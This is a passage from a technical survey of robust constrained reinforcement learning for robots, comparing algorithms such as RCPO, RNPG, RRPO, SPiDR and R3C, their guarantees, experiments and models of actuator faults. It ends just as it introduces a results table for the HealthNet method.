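The gap comes from the shape of the trade-off between the two totals. If the worst-case charging is u, the worst-case work is (2 − u)/(1 + u). This curve lies below the straight line joining "never" and "always", and the gap is the vertical distance between them at u = 0.1. With a single known p, work and charging would always add up to 2, so the trade-off would be a straight line with no gap. Some other kinds of limit, such as the peak-cost limit, can leave a gap even without uncertainty.

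Ma and colleagues set the requirement at 1 rather than the 0.1 used here, and report a gap of 21/22. But no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of charging in this example, and the formula in their proof would have the robot try to dock with probability 8, which is impossible. Their theorem still holds, because the same formulas give a real gap when the requirement can be met.

Choosing at random between two policies before each run closes the gap. With probability 0.45 the robot tries to dock at every opportunity, and otherwise it never docks. Its worst-case charging then averages 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 and its worst-case work averages 1.755, which matches the dual value. However, the robot does not charge at all in 55 per cent of its runs, and a limit on the average allows this.

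A robot that remembers the coin toss also earns more than any memoryless one. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show that memoryless policies may not be optimal in an RCMDP even when the set is rectangular. Without a cost limit, a rectangular set never requires memory. They address this by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can account for how much it has already used.

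### Repairing the multiplier method

Wang and colleagues keep the multiplier but use gradients of the worst-case scores. In the notation for costs, with θ for the policy's parameters, each iteration makes two updates:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\big(C(\pi_\theta)-\beta\big)-\eta\kappa\lambda,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(R(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,C(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

Here η and α are step sizes. The term with κ pulls λ slightly towards zero, which steadies the updates, and κ shrinks as training proceeds. The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a cap. Wang and colleagues prove that the best λ is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)) if some policy beats the limit by a margin ζ and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. For the docking robot, this bound is about 33, while the best λ is 2.45. Setting the cap too high slows convergence, and setting it too low can leave the policy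 violating the limit.

The gradients must change smoothly, but with a contamination set they don't, because the worst outcome can switch abruptly from one state to another. Wang and colleagues replace the exact worst outcome with a smooth approximation. They can then estimate everything from samples of the nominal model.

This method looks for a stationary point, where neither update would change anything, but such a point is not necessarily a good place to stop. The best memoryless docking policy is a stationary point at a λ of about 2.48. At that λ, however, it scores lower than any other docking probability, so with λ held fixed, any step from a nearby policy that raises the score moves away from it. A duality gap removes the standard reason to expect a primal-dual algorithm to find the best policy, although Ma and colleagues caution that it does not rule this out.

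Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, remove the gap by redefining a policy. As Ma and colleagues describe the method, a policy becomes a probability distribution over deterministic policies, and one of them is drawn at the start of each round, much like the coin toss. The worst-case scores are then weighted averages of the individual policies' scores, so the trade-off has no sag. According to Ganguly and colleagues, training adds each newly learned policy to the collection. L still combines two different worst cases, so the problem of maximising it for a fixed λ remains.

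### Improving one score at a time

The other four methods improve either the reward or the cost in each update, rather than adding the two scores together. Each update uses the worst dynamics for the score it improves, so it no longer matters that the worst dynamics for reward and cost differ.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, adapt Constrained Policy Optimization, which changes the policy by a small amount at a time. Their version, RCPO, goes through four steps in each iteration:

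1. Search the uncertainty set for the dynamics that minimise the current policy's reward.
2. Under those dynamics, find the policy with the highest estimated reward whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ.
3. Search the set again for the dynamics that are worst for the constraint.
4. Move to the nearest policy that satisfies an approximate version of the constraint under those dynamics.

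The final correction is for cases where the current policy breaks the limit badly. A direct extension of Constrained Policy Optimization would look for a better policy that meets the limit and is close to the current one, but in these cases there may be no such policy.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2025) turn the reward into another limit in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. As Ganguly and colleagues describe it, the algorithm sets a target for the reward, then looks for a policy that meets both the target and the cost limit by repeatedly reducing whichever shortfall is larger. The algorithm raises the target if it finds such a policy and lowers the target if it doesn't, using a binary search that halves the range of possible targets each time.

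For the docking robot, suppose the search starts with a range of 1.6 to 2. It first tries a target of 1.8, which is unachievable because it would leave at most 0.071 of charging. It then finds that 1.7 is achievable, 1.75 is not, and 1.725 is. After these four attempts, the answer must lie between 1.725 and 1.75, and further attempts approach the true optimum of 1.727. The duality gap has no effect because the algorithm never uses a Lagrange multiplier to weight charging.

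This search is slow because each target requires a full round of training. It is also sensitive to noise. If an error in the estimated scores makes a reachable target look unreachable, the search discards the half of the range that contains the answer.

Ganguly and colleagues remove the search. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises a single quantity:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{J(\pi)}{m},\ C(\pi)-\beta+\xi\Big\}$$

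J is the worst case of a cost to be minimised, which takes the place of the reward, ξ is a safety margin, and m is a large fixed number. Dividing by m makes the first term small, so the second is usually the larger whenever the policy breaks the limit, and training then reduces the cost. Once the cost is far enough below the limit, the first term is the larger and training turns to J. Let Q(s,a) be the worst-case discounted total of the selected term after action a in state s. The update is

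$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

It makes actions with a high Q less likely but never removes them in one step.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), by Ma and colleagues, uses the same kind of exponential update with a simpler rule for choosing the score. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance, the update aims to reduce that violation. Otherwise, if the policy's reward has fallen below the best recorded so far, the update aims to raise the reward. If the policy passes both tests, the algorithm saves it and records its reward as the new best.

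RRPO builds on CRPO, a 2021 method by Xu, Liang and Lan for ordinary CMDPs. CRPO can oscillate around the limit without keeping track of its best feasible policy. The printed version of RRPO leaves the policy unchanged when both tests pass, so training would stall. CRPO takes a reward step whenever the limits hold, and a working version of RRPO presumably does too.

### What the proofs guarantee

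Researchers compare these methods by how the number of iterations grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. At a rate of 1/ε², halving the error takes four times as many iterations, and at 1/ε⁴ it takes sixteen times as many.

| Method | Iterations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Robust primal-dual | 1/ε⁴ | Close to a stationary point, with the limit broken by at most 2ε if λ stays below its cap |
| Randomised policies | No count | No duality gap |
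| RCPO | No count | Bounds on the loss of reward and the violation at each step |
| Epigraph method | 1/ε⁴ × log(1/ε) | Reward within ε of the best, limit broken by at most ε |
| RNPG, margin known | 1/ε² | Reward within ε of the best, limit kept |
| RNPG, margin unknown | 1/ε⁴ | Reward within ε of the best, limit broken by at most ε |
| RRPO | 1/ε² | As for the epigraph method, plus an error that grows with the uncertainty set |

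Each iteration has to evaluate the policy's worst case, which takes about 1/ε² samples for common rectangular sets. RNPG with a known margin and RRPO therefore need about 1/ε⁴ samples in total. Ganguly and Ghosh bound the number of samples directly for their budget-tracking method. Their bound grows as 1/ε² and as the fifth power of the length of a run, so runs that are twice as long may need 32 times as many samples.

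RNPG has the strongest guarantee in the table, but that guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The faster rate requires the best policy to stay below the limit by a known margin ξ. When a higher limit would allow more reward, as it would for the docking robot, the best policy is usually exactly at the limit, so only the slower rate applies.

Ganguly and colleagues also assume that, for some number b below 1, γ times any perturbed transition probability is at most b times the nominal one. Outcomes that are impossible in the nominal model must therefore stay impossible. With γ = 0.9, no transition can become more than about 11 per cent more likely, so the two-mode machine's incident rate in fast mode could rise from 0.02 to 0.022, but not to its worn value of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1 per cent. A third assumption is that one policy is best for RNPG's combined objective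 from every starting state, which is not generally true of a CMDP.

RRPO's guarantee weakens as the set of possible dynamics grows. Ma and colleagues left this out of their first version and corrected it after a discussion during public review. Let c be the largest total variation distance between any two dynamics in the set. Both the loss of reward and the permitted violation include an error proportional to c, which training cannot remove. In the proof, the tolerance contains the term 2ℓc/(1 − γ)², where ℓ measures how sharply the policy's state visits respond to a change in the dynamics. For the two-mode machine, c is 0.03, so the term is 6ℓ. The permitted violation is therefore larger than the cost limit unless ℓ is below about 0.04. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state often enough under its worst dynamics.

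RCPO's bounds are loose for a different reason. The lower bound on reward improvement is negative, so it only limits how much reward a step can lose, although Sun and colleagues describe the bounds as guarantees of improvement. Both the permitted loss and the permitted violation shrink with the square root of δ. At the discount factor of 0.995 in their largest test, the number multiplying √δ exceeds ten million, while the total reward in their theory cannot exceed 200, so the bound is of little use unless the steps are extremely small. It also assumes that the search for the worst dynamics nearly succeeds, which is easier to ensure in a small grid than in a continuous control task.

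### Tests on small tasks

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on grid worlds, other problems with a handful of states, and small control tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary primal-dual method and with the earlier approach, which pairs robust evaluation with an ordinary policy update. They used randomly generated problems, an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, and a taxi in a 5 × 5 grid. Their contamination sets allowed 20 or 30 per cent of the transition probability to go to any state. The ordinary method broke the worst-case limit, but both robust methods kept it, and Wang and colleagues' method, which uses the proper gradient, earned more reward. The taxi task's constraint scores were random numbers, so a feasible policy there shows that the algorithm can satisfy a constraint but is little evidence of safe driving.

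Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with the epigraph method at a discount factor of 0.99, giving each 1,000 policy updates.

| Task | RNPG time | Epigraph time | Limit | RNPG result | Epigraph result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a river | 49 s | 229 s | At most 42.5 | 42.2 | 48.1 |
| Random problem | 78 s | 316 s | At least 90 | 98.7 | 108.3 |
| Frozen lake | 160 s | 561 s | At most 52.5 | 39.2 | 57.7 |
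| Garbage collection | 177 s | 400 s | At most 52.5 | 22.1 | 55.6 |

RNPG was 2.3 to 4.7 times as fast as the epigraph method. It also earned more reward in every task except the river, where the epigraph method earned more with a policy that broke the limit.

The evidence on feasibility is less clear because the paper gives inconsistent limits. Its parameter lists give the river limit as 42, which would make RNPG's policy slightly infeasible, and the garbage limit as 60, which would make the epigraph method's policy feasible.

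The perturbations in these tests were also far larger than RNPG's proof allows. To save computation, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the fixed KL radius with a penalty on divergence. With the penalty weight they used for the river, each extra unit of expected future cost multiplies the relative odds of a next state by about 22,000. RNPG's good results on the river suggest that it can work outside the proof's assumptions.

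Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on a 4 × 6 grid with a short path past hazards and a longer, safer one. They trained the policies on a grid where every move succeeded, then tested them on one where moves could slip. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, which ignores uncertainty, learned the short one. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed limit, the test raised gravity by 20 per cent, and RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. On the HalfCheetah runner, RRPO collected more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within an energy limit. However, a cap on every command could have enforced that limit, as it could the torque limit in the peak-cost test.

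Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems against a non-robust method with a constraint and a robust method without one. Only RCPO satisfied the constraint in the gambling and frozen-lake problems, while all three methods satisfied it in the third problem, a chain of states. They also trained neural networks for Point Gather, a simulated collecting task with continuous states, and added random noise to the environment. RCPO met its constraint there and earned much more reward than two non-robust methods.

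Ganguly and colleagues also extended their approach to neural networks and tested it on CartPole, with noise added to the cart's state and a cost limit of 200. Their two versions had average costs of 178 and 198, compared with 213 for a robust version of CRPO and 295 for a non-robust method. The epigraph method's cost was only 54 because it failed to learn the task. Its reward was 115, compared with about 490 for the others, and it took more than three times as long to train as either of the new versions.

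## Training with many simulated versions of the system

The state of a walking robot includes the angle and speed of every joint, which vary continuously, so no algorithm can solve the robust Bellman equation state by state. A neural network called a *critic* learns from samples to estimate the total future reward or cost. Training the critic also requires finding the worst next state that the uncertainty set allows, and there is usually no formula for that when the set covers, for example, a range of leg lengths. Most practical methods therefore replace the set with a collection of simulators whose physical parameters differ. This makes training possible but gives up much of what the provable algorithms guarantee.

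### Taking the worst of four simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues published one of the first such methods, R3C ("robust return, robust constraint"), in 2020. The policy acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, the program also feeds the same state and action to three altered simulators, which might have a longer or heavier pole, and stores all four next states. The reward critic learns from the next state with the lowest estimated future reward, and the cost critic learns from the one with the highest estimated future cost. The multiplier rises when this worst-case cost exceeds the limit.

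The main experiment used six tasks with a simulated cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Mankowitz and colleagues trained each policy with five random seeds and tested it on nine or ten physically altered versions of the system that were not used in training. They measured the return, which can reach 1,000, and the overshoot, the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit. All the policies in the table had a cost limit and were trained with D4PG, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

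| Reward in training | Cost in training | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nominal | 673 | 0.18 |
| Worst case | Nominal | 708 | 0.17 |
| Nominal | Worst case | 684 | 0.11 |
| Average | Worst case | 723 | 0.12 |
| Worst case | Worst case (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 |

Nearly all of the fall in overshoot came from using the worst-case cost, and making only the reward robust barely reduced it. R3C also reduced the overshoot from 0.19 to 0.10 and raised the return from 599 to 752 with a second algorithm, DMPO. The gain in return with D4PG is less certain, because the results varied by about 80 or 90 points around each average.

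R3C reduced the violations but did not end them. In the four tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail, the limit was between 0.1 and 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. When they changed the walker's thigh length, however, the policies trained on worst-case cost stayed far below the limit. They concluded that such training may be overly conservative.

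One weakness is that each altered simulator supplies only one step at a time. Training never runs a hundred consecutive steps with longer legs, so it may never reach the states where such a walk would end. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way can meet the limit in the nominal simulator but fail to meet it in the others.

### How an average can hide a worn machine

*Domain randomization* trains the policy on complete runs in many simulators, each with randomly drawn physical parameters. Engineers use it widely because modern simulators can run thousands of copies in parallel. It normally maximises the average reward, and the obvious way to add a safety limit is to cap the average cost. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a risk-neutral attitude to the choice of model,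 because good results in some simulators can offset a bad result in another.

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot's policy in ten simulators, with a limit of 10 on the average cost. The policy's cost is 8 in each of the nine simulators with healthy motors and 25 in the tenth, where the motor is worn. The average is 9.7, so the policy meets the limit, but anyone working near a robot with a worn motor faces two and a half times the permitted cost. Training can make this worse, because lowering the cost to 7 on the healthy robots allows it to rise to 37 on the worn one without the average exceeding the limit.

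Training on a wider range of simulators does not necessarily help. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) varied a throttle parameter in a simulated race car, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. The policy trained with domain randomization still broke the limit when they tested it on a more realistic model of the car.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the averages but raises the cost of any action whose result differs between simulators. It rests on a bound for the cost of a policy π on the real system:

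$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \overline{C}_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{D}(\pi)$$

The first term on the right is the average cost across the simulators. D̄ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L is the most the expected future cost can change when the state moves by one unit.

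Each simulated step ends slightly away from where the real step would, and each such error can make the simulator underestimate future cost by at most L times the error's size. These underestimates add up over the run, which gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this factor is 99, so if L = 1, an error of 0.01 at every step could make the simulator underestimate the total cost by 0.99 units.

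Nobody can compute D̄ without data from the real system, so SPiDR substitutes the spread between simulators. It runs the same state and action through n of them and adds up the variances of the results:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here s′ᵢ,ⱼ is component j of the next state in simulator i, such as one joint's angle. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw many simulators at random, and give each one its own group of n comparison simulators.
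2. Let the policy act in each main simulator.
3. At every step, run the same state and action through the comparison group and compute v.
4. Record the cost as c + λv, where λ is a fixed penalty weight.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any CMDP algorithm, using the original cost limit.

For example, if half the simulators put a car 0.2 metres further along than the other half, the variance is 0.01. With λ = 45, this adds a penalty of 0.45 to the cost of that step. The policy can avoid the penalty by driving so that the simulators' predictions agree, which often means driving more slowly. SPiDR doesn't search for a worst case, so it avoids the conflict between the dynamics that are worst for reward and those that are worst for cost. It also needs little extra computation. In three tasks, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep the policy within the limit, and even 32 made training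 only slightly longer.

### What the safety theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that any policy that solves the penalised problem keeps the limit on the real system. However, that theorem uses a penalty based on the true distance between simulation and reality, which SPiDR cannot measure. A second theorem connects this distance to v. With high probability, the distance is at most a multiple of v, plus a term for the remaining mismatch and terms that shrink as n grows. The two results need several assumptions:

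- Some policy can satisfy the penalised limit.
- The expected future cost changes gradually with the state. This is a strain for a walking robot on the point of falling, where a tiny change in posture can decide whether it falls, so L may be very large.
- All states lie within a bounded region.
- In every state, the real dynamics are within a small KL divergence of the simulators' average, and so is each individual simulator.
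- The predicted next states always have some minimum spread.

The last two conditions matter most for equipment faults. The KL condition excludes a seized joint that nobody simulated, and the minimum spread excludes simulators that agree completely. According to As and colleagues, the minimum spread is a mild requirement because real systems have random noise in their movements and sensors. But if engineers add the same noise to every simulator, v will be positive even though the noise contains no information about a missing fault.

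### Results on two real robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, with larger penalties for harder collisions. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and was penalised whenever a joint passed 75 per cent of its limit in either direction. They tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

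On both machines, domain randomization met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also performed better, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot.

As and colleagues also tried simply training with a stricter limit. They lowered the car's limit to 7.5 and then to zero, but the real car still broke the original limit. At zero, the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied the limit. A stricter limit applies the same margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR makes the policy more cautious where the simulators disagree.

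The real-world results depend on the penalty weight. As and colleagues recommend estimating v in simulation and choosing weights that make the penalty about as large as the cost. Engineers should then start with the largest of these weights on the real machine and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They note that even the first run is safe if the starting weight is large enough. But simulation alone cannot show how large that is, so engineers have to judge how accurate their simulators are. On the real car, a weight of 45 kept the cost within the limit and still solved the task. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, the weight that worked across several ranges of motor strength was 0.6, so engineers cannot assume that a good weight for one system will suit another.

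These trials tested the gap between a simulator and a real machine. They did not include worn or broken parts, which would widen that gap.

### A fault that every simulator omits

SPiDR compares simulators with one another, not with the real system. If every simulator models a brake in good condition, their predictions about braking will agree no matter how worn the real brake is.

As and colleagues construct an example in which all the simulators are identical. In a version with numbers filled in, a robot chooses between two doors. Each door may lead to a busy room, where every step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or to an empty room, where both are 0. The robot stays in whichever room it enters.

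| | Chance of the busy room in simulation | Chance in reality | Cost in simulation | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First door | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Second door | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 5.4. Domain randomization always picks the first door, which gives more reward and appears to be exactly at the limit, but only the second door is actually safe.

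As and colleagues use this example to show that domain randomization can fail, but SPiDR also has difficulty with it. If the rooms have positions 1 and 2, v is 0.24 for the first door and 0.25 for the second, so the safe door has the slightly larger penalty. Both values come from randomness within each simulator. With λ below 3.6, the best policy under the penalised limit still uses the first door some of the time and breaks the real limit. With λ above 3.6, no policy satisfies the penalised limit. Only λ = 3.6 gives the right answer, and that value cannot be determined from the simulators. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a minimum spread in the next state, and here the next state is certain once the robot is in a room.

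The penalty can also favour a more dangerous route. Suppose the simulators vary a robot's load but none includes a worn brake. The robot can take a steep ramp, which relies on the brake, or a detour over rough ground. The predicted positions have a standard deviation of 2 mm on the ramp, because a good brake holds any load, and 50 mm on the rough ground, where the load affects position more. The penalty per step is then 625 times as large on the detour. This pushes the policy towards the ramp, the only route where a worn brake is dangerous.

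The simulated tests are more encouraging than these examples. As and colleagues tested SPiDR and domain randomization on six tasks, deliberately leaving some physics out of training. A humanoid robot trained with variation in the strength of its hip motors, then was tested with variation in its knee motors and the friction of the ground as well. A race car trained without any forces between tyre and road, then was tested in a model that included them. SPiDR stayed within the limit in all six tasks, while domain randomization did so in none.

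The likely reason is that the included variations made the simulated versions disagree in the same situations where the missing physics mattered. Fast driving, for example, magnifies both a difference in throttle and the effect of tyre forces, so a penalty on one also guards against the other. When As and colleagues compared the total penalty with the actual difference between training and test costs, the penalty was larger in every task, but only just for the humanoid.

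A brake fault that the existing simulators don't cover would need its own simulators. Developers of fault-tolerant walking robots simulate faults by weakening or disabling motors during training, but they have to think of each fault first.

### Giving more weight to bad models

A limit on the average cost is too lenient, and a limit on the cost in the worst simulator can be too strict. Queeney and Benosman use a *risk measure* to set a limit between the two. One option is the CVaR, here applied to the simulators instead of to runs. For the ten warehouse robots, the CVaR at 100 per cent is the average cost, 9.7. At 20 per cent it is the average of the worst two, 16.5, and at 10 per cent it is the cost for the worst robot, 25. With a limit of 10, either of the stricter measures would reject the policy.

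Queeney and Benosman apply the risk measure at every step to the possible next-state distributions, rather than to the total cost of a run. They prove that, as with the CVaR of runs, this is equivalent to letting an opponent reweight the models within fixed bounds. Training needs no actual opponent and can collect all its data in one environment, which helps when engineers have no adjustable simulator.

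The method, called RAMU, has two drawbacks for worn equipment. It assumes a rectangular uncertainty set, so the opponent can choose a different model at every step, whereas wear in a motor persists. Also, the opponent can only reweight models that already have some probability, so it cannot introduce a fault that was left out.

The evidence for RAMU is mixed. In As and colleagues' simulated tests, it performed about as well as SPiDR on four standard control tasks but much worse on the race car. On the real Go1, it followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU had trained in a single environment with its default settings, and As and colleagues suggest that it might transfer better with domain randomization. The Go1 test therefore compares two complete training procedures and cannot isolate the effect of the risk measure.

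The method in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) also needs only one training environment. It records ordinary steps, then shifts each recorded next state to a nearby one with a lower expected reward or a higher expected cost. The critics learn from these altered records, so the robot never has to experience the disturbance. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these shifts give the exact worst case for a family of uncertainty sets that includes the Wasserstein set.

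In the experiments, the size of a shift depends on the percentage change in each movement. A joint that turns 8 degrees instead of 10 has shifted by 20 per cent, which is a natural way to describe a weak motor. But if the joint originally stayed still, any movement counts as an infinite change, so the set of allowed shifts excludes a joint that sags when it should hold its position. Across simulated control tasks with safety limits, the method was significantly safer under disturbances than standard constrained reinforcement learning.

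### Training against a learned opponent

Another approach is to train a second network, an opponent, to find the worst dynamics. Queeney and colleagues describe earlier opponents that pushed on a simulated robot or altered its actions. They object that an opponent's interference during data collection is undesirable on a real machine, and that each opponent covers only the type of disturbance its designers chose.

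In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) lets the opponent choose any next-state probabilities within a set distance of the nominal model. Bossens criticises R3C for relying on a few simulators, which cover a much narrower range of dynamics and require knowledge of their internal parameters.

The opponent starts from the nominal model and gradually makes the dynamics harder. Russel and colleagues had earlier trained against the estimated worst case from the start, and a single error in the critic could abruptly change the dynamics everywhere. Bossens tested both approaches on a stock-ordering problem and in two 5 × 5 grids with costly cells, training each policy 20 times. The score was the reward minus 500 times any overshoot.

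In the first grid, the learned opponent gave the best results. When the odds of a move succeeding varied, its policies scored −77, against −134 for policies trained without robustness. Policies trained on the worst-case cost from the start avoided the costly cells but never reached the goal, and scored −200. In the second grid, training on the worst-case cost from the start did better, scoring −31 against −48 for the learned opponent. In the stock-ordering problem, the learned opponent scored −3,059, while a version that computed the worst case directly scored 32. Bossens suggests that abrupt changes did less harm in this problem because any stock level can follow any other.

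Gradual training therefore helps when the full worst case is too hard to learn from at first, but it is not reliably better. The opponent chooses one set of dynamics to worsen a combined score of reward and cost, so it may miss the dynamics that raise the cost most. It also assigns a probability to every possible next state, which is practical for 25 cells but not for the continuous joint angles of a robot. Bossens addressed training for RCMDPs again in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

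### Disturbances that build up over time

Most of these methods allow a new disturbance at every step, although many real faults persist or grow. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy against disturbances that are linked over time. These disturbances affect only what the policy observes, so they resemble a drifting sensor more than a worn motor. One example is a warehouse robot whose position signal drifts steadily sideways until the robot enters a hazardous area.

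In their model, the error can change by only a limited amount from one step to the next, and the total error must stay within a fixed bound. The permitted change grows after every non-zero error. Once it reaches twice the fixed bound, the error can jump from any permitted value to any other, so the previous error no longer limits the next one.

To defend against these errors, TCRL calculates which actions the policy might take if its observation were wrong. A critic then estimates the cost of the most harmful of those actions, and training keeps this estimate within the limit. The printed training formula uses the least harmful action, which contradicts the paper's definition and is presumably a mistake. To make it harder for an attacker to learn from the rewards, two further constraints keep their sequence from becoming too predictable or changing too abruptly.

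Xu and colleagues tested a simulated ball and a simulated car on two tasks each, with ten random seeds. The table gives the average cost under their linked attack.

| Task | No robust training | Trained against a conventional cost-raising attack | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

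TCRL had the lowest cost in all four tasks, and by a wide margin with the ball. The paper's headline figure, a 190-fold reduction in cost, is less informative because it compares TCRL's 0.18 in the last task with 34.5 for a policy trained on random noise, while the strongest alternative had a cost of 0.36. Under the conventional cost-raising attack, the policy trained against that attack had a lower cost than TCRL in every task, so each of the two methods had the lower cost under the kind of attack it was trained against.

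The linked attack may also be weaker than its name, "worst-case", implies. It is designed to raise the cost and lower the reward, but TCRL earned more reward under attack than without it in all four tasks, including 900 against 760 in the last one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's defensive habits, which give up some reward in normal conditions, but the attack was still not the worst case for reward, since the policy earned less with no attack at all.

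## Robots with worn or failed actuators

A motor that fails halfway through a task usually stays broken. *CAPABLE* (2026), a method for robot arms, models a lasting fault f as a switch from the nominal dynamics p₀ to p_f. The policy does not observe f and has to infer it from how the arm moves. An uncertainty set for such a robot would contain one p_f for each fault the robot has to survive without exceeding its cost limit. To build that set, engineers first need to write each fault as a change in the dynamics.

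### How faults change the motion

Many policies for legged robots choose a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller converts the target into torque. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, use a standard formula for this on Kyon, a four-legged robot that weighs 68 kg:

$$\tau=K_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

Here q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, K_p is 300 and K_d is 10. A stationary joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets a command of 30 newton-metres. A weak motor delivers this torque multiplied by an effectiveness k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.25 it delivers 7.5 newton-metres, and at k = 0 the joint swings freely.

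Other faults need other changes to the dynamics.

| Fault | Effect on the dynamics |
|---|---|
| Locked joint | The angle stays fixed whatever the torque |
| Actuator stuck on | A constant push is added to every command |
| Slow response | The robot executes a command from several steps earlier |
| Friction | A torque opposes the motion, most strongly near zero speed |
| Backlash | After each reversal, the motor turns through a gap before the limb moves |
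| Compliance | The limb bends away from its commanded angle under load |
| Weak battery | Every motor loses torque at high speed |

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, combine established models of several of these effects in a simulation benchmark called RoboStress. Their friction torque is

$$\eta=-\operatorname{sgn}(\dot q)\Big[F_c+(F_s-F_c)\,e^{-(\dot q/v_s)^2}\Big]-\sigma\dot q$$

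F_s is the friction that the motor must overcome to start moving, and F_c is the lower friction once it moves. The constant v_s sets how quickly friction falls from F_s to F_c as speed increases, and σ adds friction that grows with speed. An effectiveness k cannot reproduce the effect of starting friction, because a motor at half strength still responds a little to a small command, while a joint with high starting friction does not move until the torque exceeds F_s.

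Backlash comes from the gap between gear teeth, which widens with wear. If the limb can lead or lag the motor by up to an angle B, the motor has to turn by 2B after each reversal before the limb follows. The same motor angle can therefore correspond to different limb angles, depending on which way the joint last moved.

Friction can also help a robot support a load. *The dynamic effect of mechanical losses of actuators* (Sim and Ramos, 2020) shows that friction makes a legged robot behave as if it had more inertia, but that robots with high gearing and inefficient actuators can hold up heavier loads while standing still. The friction that most hinders walking may therefore also help most to prevent a collapse, so the dynamics that are worst for reward can differ from those that are worst for cost, even within a single joint.

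*Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) deals with cheap motors that take more than 50 milliseconds to respond. A policy that acts 50 times a second sends two more commands before the first takes effect. The next state then depends on commands that were sent earlier but haven't yet taken effect, so the policy needs a record of them to predict what will happen.

A weak battery affects all the joints together. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) tested a rough equivalent by reducing the strength of every joint of a simulated four-legged robot at once. When the joints lost less than 25 per cent of their strength, performance fell by less than 2.5 per cent. With larger losses, the robot stopped walking and used its remaining strength to stay upright.

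### HealthNet: estimating the strength of each joint

Zhang, Wang and Zuo, in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's action by it. With a the chosen action, h the health values and ⊙ multiplication joint by joint, the robot executes

$$a_{\text{executed}}=h\odot a$$

A joint with a health of 0.6 carries out 60 per cent of its command. The robot has no sensor for joint health, so a neural network called HealthNet estimates it from the current observation and the last ten observations and actions. The simulator provides the true values, and training reduces the squared difference between them and the estimates. The policy receives the estimates along with its usual observations, and it learns to rely less on weak joints and more on strong ones.

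HealthNet can only detect weakness in a joint that the robot is using. If the command is zero, the executed action is also zero whatever the joint's health, so a weak motor can go unnoticed until the policy next uses it.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker, the four-legged Unitree Go2, the two-legged Cassie and a Panda arm. They set different joints to combinations of five health levels, from 1 down to 0, which gave 14,716 test conditions, and averaged the results over three training seeds. The table gives some of the results, as reward for the walking robots and success rates for the arm.

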